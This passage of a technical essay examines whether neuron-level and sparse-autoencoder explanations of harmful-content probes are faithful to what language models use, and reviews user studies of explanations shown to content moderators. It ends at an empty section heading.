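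To test the language model, a team has to change the neuron during the forward pass (the computation from the input through the layers to the output), let the later layers compute with the new value, and check the model's output. The two kinds of experiment can give different results when, as in the earlier example, the model uses only neuron A and the probe reads only neuron B. Suppose B, in layer 9, copies A, in layer 5. The model answers "harmful" when A's activation is above 1, and the probe flags the text when B's activation is above 1. Both neurons have an activation of 2 on the threat to the neighbor.

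| Change | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Flag | Harmful |
| B set to zero in the saved activations | No flag | Harmful |
| B set to zero during the forward pass | No flag | Harmful |
| A set to zero in the saved activations | Flag | Harmful |
| A set to zero during the forward pass | No flag | Harmless |

The flag requires B, which has no effect on the model's answer. A has no weight in the probe, so editing the saved copy of A does not change the flag. But setting A to zero during the forward pass removes the flag, because layer 9 then copies the zero into B.

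Altering the inputs to SIREN's final network tests only the detector. Changing the same neurons inside the underlying language model, and recording the detector's score and the model's answer, would show whether the neurons affect both.

### Neurons that a probe ranks highly and neurons that a model uses

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, made their changes inside the model. They studied tense, number and gender in multilingual BERT, mostly in its residual coordinates. They compared three ways of ranking these neurons: by the weights of a linear probe, by repeatedly adding whichever neuron most improved a different kind of probe, and, most simply, by the difference between a neuron's average activations for, say, past and present tense.

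They warn against judging a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of a probe that reads the top ones, because that accuracy also depends on the quality of the probe. In some cases, one type of probe did better with randomly ordered neurons, or even with the ranking reversed, than another type did with its own best neurons. A small probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its neurons are well chosen.

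They also warn that the neurons most useful to a probe for detecting a property may not be the ones the model uses. To test this, they changed the top-ranked neurons, ran the remaining layers and looked at the word BERT predicted. A change counted as successful only if it altered just that property, for example by turning "makes" into "made" rather than "and". The ranking that added neurons one by one gave the best small sets for probing but generally had the weakest effect on BERT's output. The ranking by difference in averages usually did best. For number in Spanish, changing the 60 neurons it ranked highest in layer 2 gave the right word in the wrong form 35% of the time, while the ranking by probe weights needed 110 neurons to reach 28%. In XLM-R, a second model, these two rankings did about equally well.

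The method of changing the neurons mattered even more than the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, setting the top 50 neurons to zero caused errors on only 1% of words, none involving gender. Pushing the same 50 neurons toward their averages for the opposite gender caused errors on 49% of words, and 37% of all words were correct except for their gender. Testing only by setting neurons to zero would have made these neurons seem irrelevant.

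However, the pushes were very large. The top-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between the two averages, a dose of −15 on the scale of Ahmad and colleagues. The experiment shows that these neurons can control gender in BERT's output, but it is weaker evidence about what they do on an ordinary sentence, because activations this extreme probably never occur in normal use.

### Redundancy and self-repair

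Redundancy can make a neuron look irrelevant even though the model uses it. If the model outputs "harmful" whenever either of two neurons has an activation above 1, and both have an activation of 2 on a threat, ablating one doesn't change the output. The model's reliance on them shows up only when both are ablated.

Self-repair can also hide a neuron's role, because later parts of the model make up for some of the loss when the neuron is ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the model's score for the correct next token. If ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

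They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete and varied greatly between texts, though on some it more than made up for the loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. For one head, this happened on every token tested when they set its output to zero, and on about 91% of tokens when they replaced its output with activations from another text.

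Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, changed the activation of the one or two neurons that mattered most, and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and directions to the answer. Most of these contributions followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

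where $\lambda$ is the dose given to the main neurons, and $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later neuron is a counterweight that always pushes against the main signal.

Suppose a main neuron contributes $4\lambda$ to the answer and a counterweight contributes $-2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ scales the main signal. In the unaltered model, $\lambda$ is 1 and the total is $4 - 2 = 2$. Removing the main signal sets $\lambda$ to zero, so both contributions become zero and the total falls by 2 rather than 4. The drop is smaller because the counterweight has lost the signal it was opposing, though it can look as if the counterweight repaired half the damage.

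Of the 81 candidates, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well. But Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and their main experiments used a single task, so it is unclear how much self-repair works this way in general. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated.

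Self-repair cannot explain the weak mean ablation results for AI-written text, because no later layers ran after the change. But it could affect any experiment that changes neurons inside a model. For example, suppressing hallucination neurons caused only a small loss of accuracy, but those neurons may do more than that loss suggests. Before calling a neuron irrelevant, a team should ablate it together with its near-copies, and try a full patch as well as mean ablation.

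### When a patch creates the effect it seems to reveal

Patching can also make an unused part of a model look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a direction, such as a probe's weight vector. This copies one weighted combination of neurons and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that simply outputs its input $x$. The units have activations of $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is

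$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so the network normally uses only unit 3. Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. The sum of those two units has to rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The new activations are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output that an input of 5 would give, even though the patch did not change unit 3.

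They report a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. Patching all the feedforward units of layer 8 strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single direction among the same units weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream at the same point kept almost all of its effect in the equivalent test, and they consider such patches less prone to the problem.

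Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test would also classify unit 3 in the small network as an illusion. Once they remove the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They add that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their view, such results are just facts about representations spread over many neurons.

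Their criticism of the test is convincing, but the original worry still applies when explaining a flag. Unit 2 never changes in an ordinary run of the small network, so it would be wrong to say that it helped produce the output. Copying the units' own values avoids the error in this case. With unit 1 set to 5 and unit 2 left at zero, as on the donor input, the output stays at 1. A team testing a sparse probe should therefore patch the selected neurons' own values, and be suspicious if patching a direction has a large effect when patching the whole layer has none.

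### Changing harm neurons and asking the model

To show that the language model uses a harm probe's neurons, an experiment has to change those neurons during the forward pass and record whether the model still calls the text harmful. Related experiments each do part of this. Zhao and colleagues recorded the model's answers about harm, but they changed a harmfulness direction instead of a sparse probe's neurons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, 2026) measured refusals instead of stated judgments. In ten models that read both text and images, they found that refusal of harmful text depends on few neurons, while the response to harmful images is spread across many.

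The true-or-false experiment by Ahmad and colleagues shows that a stated judgment can depend heavily on very few neurons. In each of the four models, swapping the activations of one or two feedforward neurons removed 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Judgments of harm may be spread across more neurons, since harm covers many different things, whereas the true and false statements differed in only one detail.

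A version for harm could pair the threat to burn down the neighbor's house with an offer to paint it, and ask the model to answer "A" for harmful or "B" for harmless. The team would copy the selected neurons' activations from the offer into the threat, at the layers where the probe reads them, and record both the probe's score and the model's preference for "A". It would then repeat the patch with matched control neurons. If the probe's score fell but the model's answer didn't change, the team would also need to patch the selected neurons together with their near-copies, because the model might be getting the same information from the near-copies.

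## Do other internal features give better reasons than neurons?

A developer can train the same kind of sparse probe on units that are easier to name than neurons. The usual way to convert the language model's activations into such units is with a sparse autoencoder. A simpler alternative is to train a separate probe for each kind of harm.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations, without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of features $z$, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

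$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $f$ typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. In the standard version, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimizes the average of

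$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty like a sparse probe's, but it applies to feature activations rather than weights. It limits how many features are active at once, though the dictionary can be huge. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active features.

Researchers hope that each feature will have a single meaning, because a long list has room for concepts that share neurons in the model. The earlier example had three concepts in two neurons, with activations $n_1$ and $n_2$. An encoder could separate them by computing

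- threats: $\max(0,\; n_1 - \tfrac{4}{3} n_2)$
- recipes: $\max(0,\; n_2 - \tfrac{3}{4} n_1)$
- military history: $\max(0,\; 2.5\,n_1 + 2.5\,n_2 - 2.5)$

| Text | $n_1$, $n_2$ | Threats | Recipes | Military history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Military history | 0.8, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threat to poison someone's dinner | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

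The text on military history activates both neurons but only one feature, so all three features can have simple names. In the last row, this encoder wrongly represents a threat about food as military history with a little cooking. If such threats are rare in the training text, the mistake adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct it.

Training doesn't label the features either. Researchers name them the way they name neurons, by looking at the texts that activate them most.

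### How a probe on features gives a reason

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) gives a complete example, although it predicts from a clinical trial's protocol whether the trial will finish or stop early. Shen used an autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One language model named 11,082 of the features. A second model, given only a feature's name, had to pick out the passages where that feature was active, and 1,772 names passed. Shen then trained an L1 probe on 6,000 past trials, setting each named concept to 1 if it was present anywhere in the protocol and 0 if not. The probe kept 162 concepts.

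With inputs of 0 and 1, the score before the sigmoid is the bias plus the weights of the concepts that are present. Each concept therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{w_j}$. For one study of rectal cancer, the explanation was:

| Concept found in the protocol | Factor on the odds of stopping early |
|---|---|
| Prior treatment within a specific time window | 1.25 |
| Specific tumor stage or grade | 1.25 |
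| Specific drug names or classes | 0.65 |
| Severe or advanced disease | 0.70 |
| Specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites | 0.78 |
| The 30 other concepts together | 1.92 |

The bias is zero, so the odds are the product of these factors, 1.06. That is a probability of 0.52, so the probe predicts that the trial will stop early. Each named concept also comes with the passage where its feature was most active.

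A harm detector could use the same format, with concepts such as "threat of violence". Inputs of 0 and 1 solve two of the problems with neurons, since every weight is on the same scale and zero clearly means the concept is absent. They don't solve the problem of suppressors, because a concept can still get a weight for cancelling another.

The example also shows how an exact explanation can mislead. The factors for the five named concepts multiply to 0.55, which alone would give a probability of 0.36 and the opposite prediction. The 30 unnamed concepts decided the outcome. The passage quoted for "cancer subtypes or anatomical sites" is about people with limited legal capacity, though a reader can catch this mistake because the passage appears next to the concept's name.

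### Are probes on features more accurate?

A probe trained on meaningful units might also perform better when data is scarce or messy. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they trained an L1 probe on the autoencoder features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They compared it with methods that used the ordinary activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network.

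Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding probes on autoencoder features to a practitioner's options improves test results when the practitioner picks whichever method does best on validation data. This avoids making autoencoders look good by trying many and reporting the best test result. The practitioner would have picked the feature probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them as an option slightly lowered average performance. They gave no overall benefit when training data were scarce or unbalanced. Compared directly with logistic regression, they did no better with mislabeled data and often did worse on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

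In one failure, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but fell to 0.64 on French translations because it isn't active on the French phrase at all. A moderation team that relied on a "threats" feature would need to check it in every language its users write.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, got better results on actual moderation data. They applied an autoencoder with about 512,000 features to GPT-4o's residual stream, using 2,610 passages that experts labeled for categories such as harassment and violence. Probes on each feature's highest activation in the passage beat probes on the ordinary activations. With the most training data, a harassment probe that used only ten features was competitive. Ten features are few enough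 for a reviewer to read, unlike the 571 neurons that SIREN selected from a much smaller model.

Part of this advantage probably comes from reading the whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token, and in those tests probes on features won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest activation across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the competing probes could also combine information from all tokens, using learned attention weights. Tillman and Mossing did not compare against such probes. Their probes on features also generalized worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests, including one from English to other languages.

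For explaining flags, a tie in accuracy would be enough, and even a small loss might be acceptable. But the most readable version can lose several points of accuracy. Shen's probe on present-or-absent concepts had a balanced accuracy of 64.8% on trial completion, while a probe on the features' actual activations reached 69.3%. On predicting whether a trial would be larger than the median, the gap was ten points. Shen did not use the more accurate probe for explanations because its five largest contributions made up only 2 to 3% of a prediction.

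### Do the names fit better?

Shen also used the same kind of probe to select units from three sets: autoencoder features, neurons, and random directions in the activation space. A language model named each selected unit, and a second model tried to use the name to separate ten passages that activated the unit from ten that did not. The activating passages were those with the strongest activations in the standard test, and ranged from weak to strong in the harder test.

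| Task | Units | Number selected | Names that passed the standard test | Names that passed the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completion | Autoencoder features | 162 | 46% | 25% |
| Trial completion | Neurons | 92 | 25% | 7% |
| Trial completion | Random directions | 162 | 20% | 4% |
| Sample size | Autoencoder features | 107 | 38% | 16% |
| Sample size | Neurons | 28 | 18% | 7% |
| Sample size | Random directions | 107 | 16% | 7% |

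On trial completion, the probe on features was also the most accurate, at 64.8%, compared with 56.9% for neurons and 62.9% for random directions.

The names of features are clearly better, but by less than the table suggests. The probe on features was limited to units whose names had already passed a similar test, while the units available to the other two probes were unscreened. Even after this screening, more than half of the selected features failed when Shen named and tested them again on new text. The harder test is also more relevant, because Shen's probe counts a concept as present even if its feature is only weakly active on a single token.

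The neurons were also at a disadvantage because they were coordinates of the layer's activation vector, the kind of neuron least likely to have individual meanings, and because Shen discarded their negative values. Feedforward units might have given better reasons.

A second experiment avoids the screening problem. Experts had annotated the entry criteria of 1,000 trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen found the best single unit of each kind on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. Features detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, random directions detected 19, and neurons detected 5. The random set was as large as the autoencoder's dictionary, so the features' lead over random directions cannot be explained by a larger number of candidates.

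A feature's label can fit most examples and still be wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature of Llama 3.1 8B that an automated method had labeled "references to coffee". It was active on the letters "coff", and therefore on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" and similar words. The feature had a consistent effect, but the label described it wrongly. Another feature, labeled as exposure to hazards, was also active on a sentence about a photographer getting the right exposure. A probe that gave this feature a positive weight could flag a photography lesson, with "hazards" given as the reason.

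Ronge and colleagues also found features that matched their labels well, including a different coffee feature that worked in German and Japanese. Their study shows a kind of mistake to look for, but they chose the examples and did not count how often labels fail.

### Comparing autoencoders with partly random ones

The strongest criticism concerns the tests that researchers use to judge autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders normally, then trained others with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. If the standard tests really detected meaningful features, the normal ones should have won easily. These are their headline results:

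| Test | Partly random | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with which a model uses a feature's description to predict where it is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy of a probe on a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the "random" version that came closest to normal autoencoders was only partly random. Its encoder was fully trained, and its decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but this rule lets a direction move from a random start to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any chosen concept.

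Autoencoders with completely fixed parts did much worse on some tests. With random decoder directions, the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, and with a random encoder, only about 30% of features got descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. So training does help, which agrees with Shen's finding that completely random directions are harder to name. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against autoencoders.

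Their result on probes is the most damaging for explanations of flags. In one setting, the best single feature of an autoencoder with random decoder directions predicted a concept as accurately as the best feature of a normal one (0.70 for both). A dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that match almost any label by chance, so a probe finding a feature that predicts harassment well is weak evidence that the feature represents harassment.

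They also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 true features, some common and some very rare. Four types of autoencoder, all with the right dictionary size, accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Many harms that moderators care about are rare in ordinary text, so a general-purpose autoencoder may have no feature for them.

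### Different runs, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The autoencoders for Pythia 160M had about 32,000 features each, of which 42% were shared. Those for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 each, of which 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

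Some of the unshared features had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, so they were not all noise. Any single autoencoder therefore misses some features a person could name. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK autoencoders.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defense, finding that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The others have weak individual effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms. Groups of unstable features also tend to cover the same few dimensions in every run, though each run divides those dimensions differently. This resembles the earlier finding that groups of similar neurons are more stable than their members.

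A moderation team can avoid much of the practical problem by keeping one autoencoder and retraining only the probe. The available features then stay the same, although the new probe may use different ones. If the company replaces the language model, the team will need a new autoencoder, and the old reasons may have no exact equivalents. Because the features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values, it is hard to claim that a particular list of them is the language model's own set of concepts.

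### Reasons that name a kind of harm

SIREN's single label cannot distinguish a threat from a recipe for nerve gas. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to provide more specific labels with *Safe-SAIL*, a database of 2,059 autoencoder features from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find candidates, they had a language model rewrite each harmful text to remove one concept and change as little else as possible. In a description of a shooting game, for example, "terrorist organizations" became "enemy forces". A useful feature should be active on the original and inactive on the rewrite. This is better than comparing harmful texts with unrelated harmless ones, because it removes many of the shortcuts that probes learn.

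The descriptions are less impressive. When the best of three models wrote them, the activations predicted from a description had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real ones. Weng and colleagues consider a description understandable to people if it scores above 0.2, and 80% did. But Huang and colleagues had found serious errors even in neuron descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The number of safety features also depends on the developer's settings. At one layer, an autoencoder with 20 features active at a time yielded 366 safety features, one with 200 yielded 1,160, and one with 2,000 yielded none.

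One of their case studies shows how such a list can miss the reason for a judgment. Weng and colleagues found three features associated with pornographic websites and asked the model about the purpose of 20 such sites. The model confidently identified onlyfans.com as an adult site, but the three features were hardly active on it, so the model must have relied on something else. Weng and colleagues did not test whether their features explain a detector's flags.

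Training one probe per category gives a specific reason more directly. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) did this for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe was trained on the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention blocks for ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. A text gets 55 scores, and the highest is its overall harm score. Unlike a binary probe, which could report only "harmful", this kind of detector could report "weapons".

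However, the probes for different categories are nearly the same. Shah and colleagues found that in every layer but one, a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 weight vectors. If the vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, all 55 probes would rank any set of texts in the same order, and the highest-scoring category would depend only on each probe's bias and scale. The probes' top-scoring words also overlap. Nine of the top ten for "Weapon" in layer 16 were also in the top ten for "Data Theft" in layer 19, including "Talal", "Halifax" and "Fairfield".

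The training data probably explain much of this. Every probe was trained to separate one kind of harm from the same sort of ordinary instructions, so each could succeed by detecting whatever distinguishes harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts. To learn what is specific to weapons, a probe would also need other harms among its negative examples. The existing 55 scores can be presented as category-specific reasons, but there is little evidence that they identify the right category. Average accuracy also fell from 90% on familiar data to 65% on outside data.

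### Better names do not make an explanation more faithful

Autoencoder features improve naming, but not reliably enough for a reviewer to trust an untested name. They do not by themselves make an explanation more faithful to the flag, because a linear probe's contributions add up exactly to its score whether its inputs are neurons or features. Fomin's shortcuts, which were autoencoder features, show that an exact explanation can still describe a bad reason.

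Features can still help indirectly if they let a probe use fewer units, because a short list then leaves out less. Tillman and Mossing's ten-feature harassment probe is promising for this reason, but in Shen's probe the five listed concepts made up on average only 38% of the total absolute weight of the concepts present. Shen also tested the quoted passages by deleting them, which changed the predicted chance of stopping early 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages did. The ratios were 1.4 and 1.2 for the passages that two language models cited for their own predictions. When the task was to estimate the number of participants, all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9. The passages therefore affect the probe's predictions, but the test would give the same result if every concept had the wrong name.

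Faithfulness can get worse if a team adds an autoencoder to explain a detector that does not use one. Suppose the detector is a dense linear probe with weights $w$ on the activations $x$. Its score splits into

$$w^\top x + b = \big(b + w^\top b_{\text{dec}}\big) + \sum_j (w^\top d_j)\, z_j + w^\top (x - \hat{x}).$$

The sum gives each feature's contribution, and the last term comes from the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' normal autoencoders, that part held 15% of the variance. Its share of a harm score could be much larger or smaller, since the probe uses only one direction. A team can compute this term for every flag and should show it next to the named features. If the score passes the cutoff only because of the last term, no feature explains the flag. The score cannot be split this way for a detector with a nonlinear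 final network, such as SIREN.

Whether the language model uses the features is also a separate question. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) points out that describing a feature by the texts that activate it does not show what would change if the feature were absent. Liu and Deng looked instead for features whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of output words, such as forms of "trust". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models qualified, though this share depends on the cutoffs they chose. In 88 to 100% of pairs in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, setting such a feature to zero changed the model's score for the associated word more than ablating a control feature did.

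That is good evidence that these features affect the next word, but a feature that promotes the word "threat" may not affect whether the model classifies a message as threatening. To find out, a team would have to run the same test as for a probe's neurons, changing the feature inside the model and asking the model whether the message is harmful.

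## Do such explanations help people review moderation decisions?

Even a stable, well-named and faithful explanation is worth showing only if it helps someone do their job. In moderation, it might help reviewers or auditors. A reviewer decides whether a single flagged post breaks a rule. An auditor studies thousands of decisions, including posts the detector passed, to find the kinds of text it gets wrong.

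A reviewer looking at the threat to burn down a neighbor's house already has the text and needs to know within seconds which rule it might break and which words to look at. How the detector reached its score hardly matters to the reviewer, but it matters to an auditor because the same mechanism will produce the same mistake again. Auditors have days to investigate, and even an unnamed neuron is useful to them if it keeps appearing in wrong flags.

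### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, mostly concerns decisions about single posts. Article 17 requires hosting services, such as social networks, to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content as illegal or against their terms. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the legal or contractual ground, and an explanation of why the content falls under it. It must also disclose any use of automation to detect the content or make the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from most small ones, to let users contest these decisions for free for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise how platforms decide these complaints, and platforms may not rely on automation alone.

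Neither article mentions weights or neurons. A notice that neuron 1,204 in layer 9 was highly active could not serve as the statement of reasons, because it would give no ground for the decision and no explanation of why the post falls under that ground. Article 20 makes the effect of explanations on reviewers important, because a staff member who approves every suggestion shown on the screen adds little to the automated decision.

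### Professionals became faster but not more accurate

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) is the most realistic study of reviewers. It timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat as they each judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings. One setting showed only the post, another added a general description of the rule the post had supposedly broken, and the third tagged the relevant words in the post itself. In a post that compares immigrants to parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanizing.

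The moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The general description saved no time. People who know the policy well gain little from rereading it, and in a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the description only when in doubt, while 12% said they had ignored it.

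With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. All three had worked with tags in their first setting, when the posts were still unfamiliar, which may explain why they were slower.

One post in ten broke no rule, so any reason shown with it was wrong. Another one in ten broke a rule but came with the wrong reason. The moderators' accuracy did not change significantly on either kind of post. This is reassuring because it means that wrong reasons did not mislead them, but it also means that the tags did not help them catch wrong flags, which is the main purpose of an appeal. The accuracy figures are less reliable than the times because Calabrese and colleagues compared the moderators' decisions with labels from crowdworkers, who may know less about hate speech policy.

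### Accuracy gains among crowdworkers

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) did find a gain in accuracy. Its 100 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Clickworker, each judged about 63 posts. For some participants, a tagging model marked either the social groups a post mentioned or its intent, such as a threat or an insult. Others saw random tags, to test whether highlighting of any kind would help, or a classifier's confidence in its verdict.

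| Shown with the post | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 27.0 | – |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 | – |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 | – |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points and random tags did not raise it, so the content of the tags mattered. Participants with intent tags also beat the classifier's 70% accuracy by nine points. The paper's figure of 12.9% for this difference is the relative gain.

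Every kind of tag slowed the crowdworkers down, whereas tags had made the Snapchat moderators faster. Presumably the tags helped the professionals find what they already knew to look for, but gave the crowdworkers something new to think about. An intent tag also nearly gives the answer, because a post with a phrase marked as a threat is very probably hateful. Participants could have done well by following the tagging model without thinking much about the post, and average accuracy does not show how they did when the model was wrong.

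*BiasX* (2023) tested written explanations of what a post implies, with 454 crowdworkers and 30 posts. A toxicity classifier had misjudged 20 of the posts, ten toxic and ten harmless. Explanations written by experts raised workers' accuracy by 7.2% on these toxic posts and 7.7% on these harmless ones.

The result on harmless posts is the best evidence so far that explanations can help people catch wrong flags. But the experts' explanations were always correct, and one such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate" reveals what the decision should be. A team with a correct explanation for every post would no longer need a reviewer. Calabrese and colleagues had a similar problem. They used human annotations for their tags because the best available model for producing them had an F1 of only about 53%.

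### The cost of wrong explanations

*BiasX* also tested explanations written by GPT-3.5, which are closer to what a company could deploy. These explanations raised accuracy on the difficult toxic posts by only 2.4%, and just 60% of them were correct on those posts. In one case, GPT-3.5 described a subtly toxic post as harmless. Only 39.8% of the workers who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw none. Explanations also added four to five seconds to the median time per post, and even just naming the targeted group in one or two words added four.

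Over-reliance means relying on a detector or its explanation even when it is wrong. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested how easily persuasive text can cause it. For each of 100 tweets, GPT-3 argued both that the tweet was hateful and that it was not, regardless of which was true. A total of 2,400 people rated how hateful the tweets were on a scale from 1 to 5.

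| | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Argument that the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Argument that it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both arguments side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

One-sided arguments changed the ratings in three of the four cases. Wang, Hee and colleagues report that explanations could lead people to misjudge roughly 20% of the tweets. They count a tweet as misjudged if the majority verdict differed from the one reached without an explanation. The 20% figure probably overstates the effect, because only three people rated each tweet in each condition and different people took part in each round, so some verdicts would have changed anyway.

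Showing both arguments barely changed the average ratings. It reduced misjudgments most when GPT-3 reasoned step by step, but those paired arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 raters did not scroll to the end. Reading that many words takes about 40 seconds at an ordinary pace, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post.

In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) looked for over-reliance on AI in fact-checking. They showed 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists eight news items with verdicts from a simulated AI system that was designed to be wrong on two of the items. Some participants saw only the verdict. Others also saw highlighted passages with a readability rating, or a short written explanation, all prepared by people. With the system's help, accuracy rose from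 73% to 82% among crowdworkers and from 88% to 89% among journalists.

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased the crowdworkers' trust in the system. Schmitt and colleagues warn that explanations can also lead crowdworkers to trust it blindly when it is wrong. Their analysis does not establish this, because it does not compare people who saw explanations with people who did not. It does show that both groups agreed with the system less often when it was wrong, and that journalists accepted its wrong verdicts less often than crowdworkers did. *BiasX* and the GPT-3 survey are better evidence that wrong explanations cause mistakes, although neither tested professionals.

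### Why these studies do not test faithfulness

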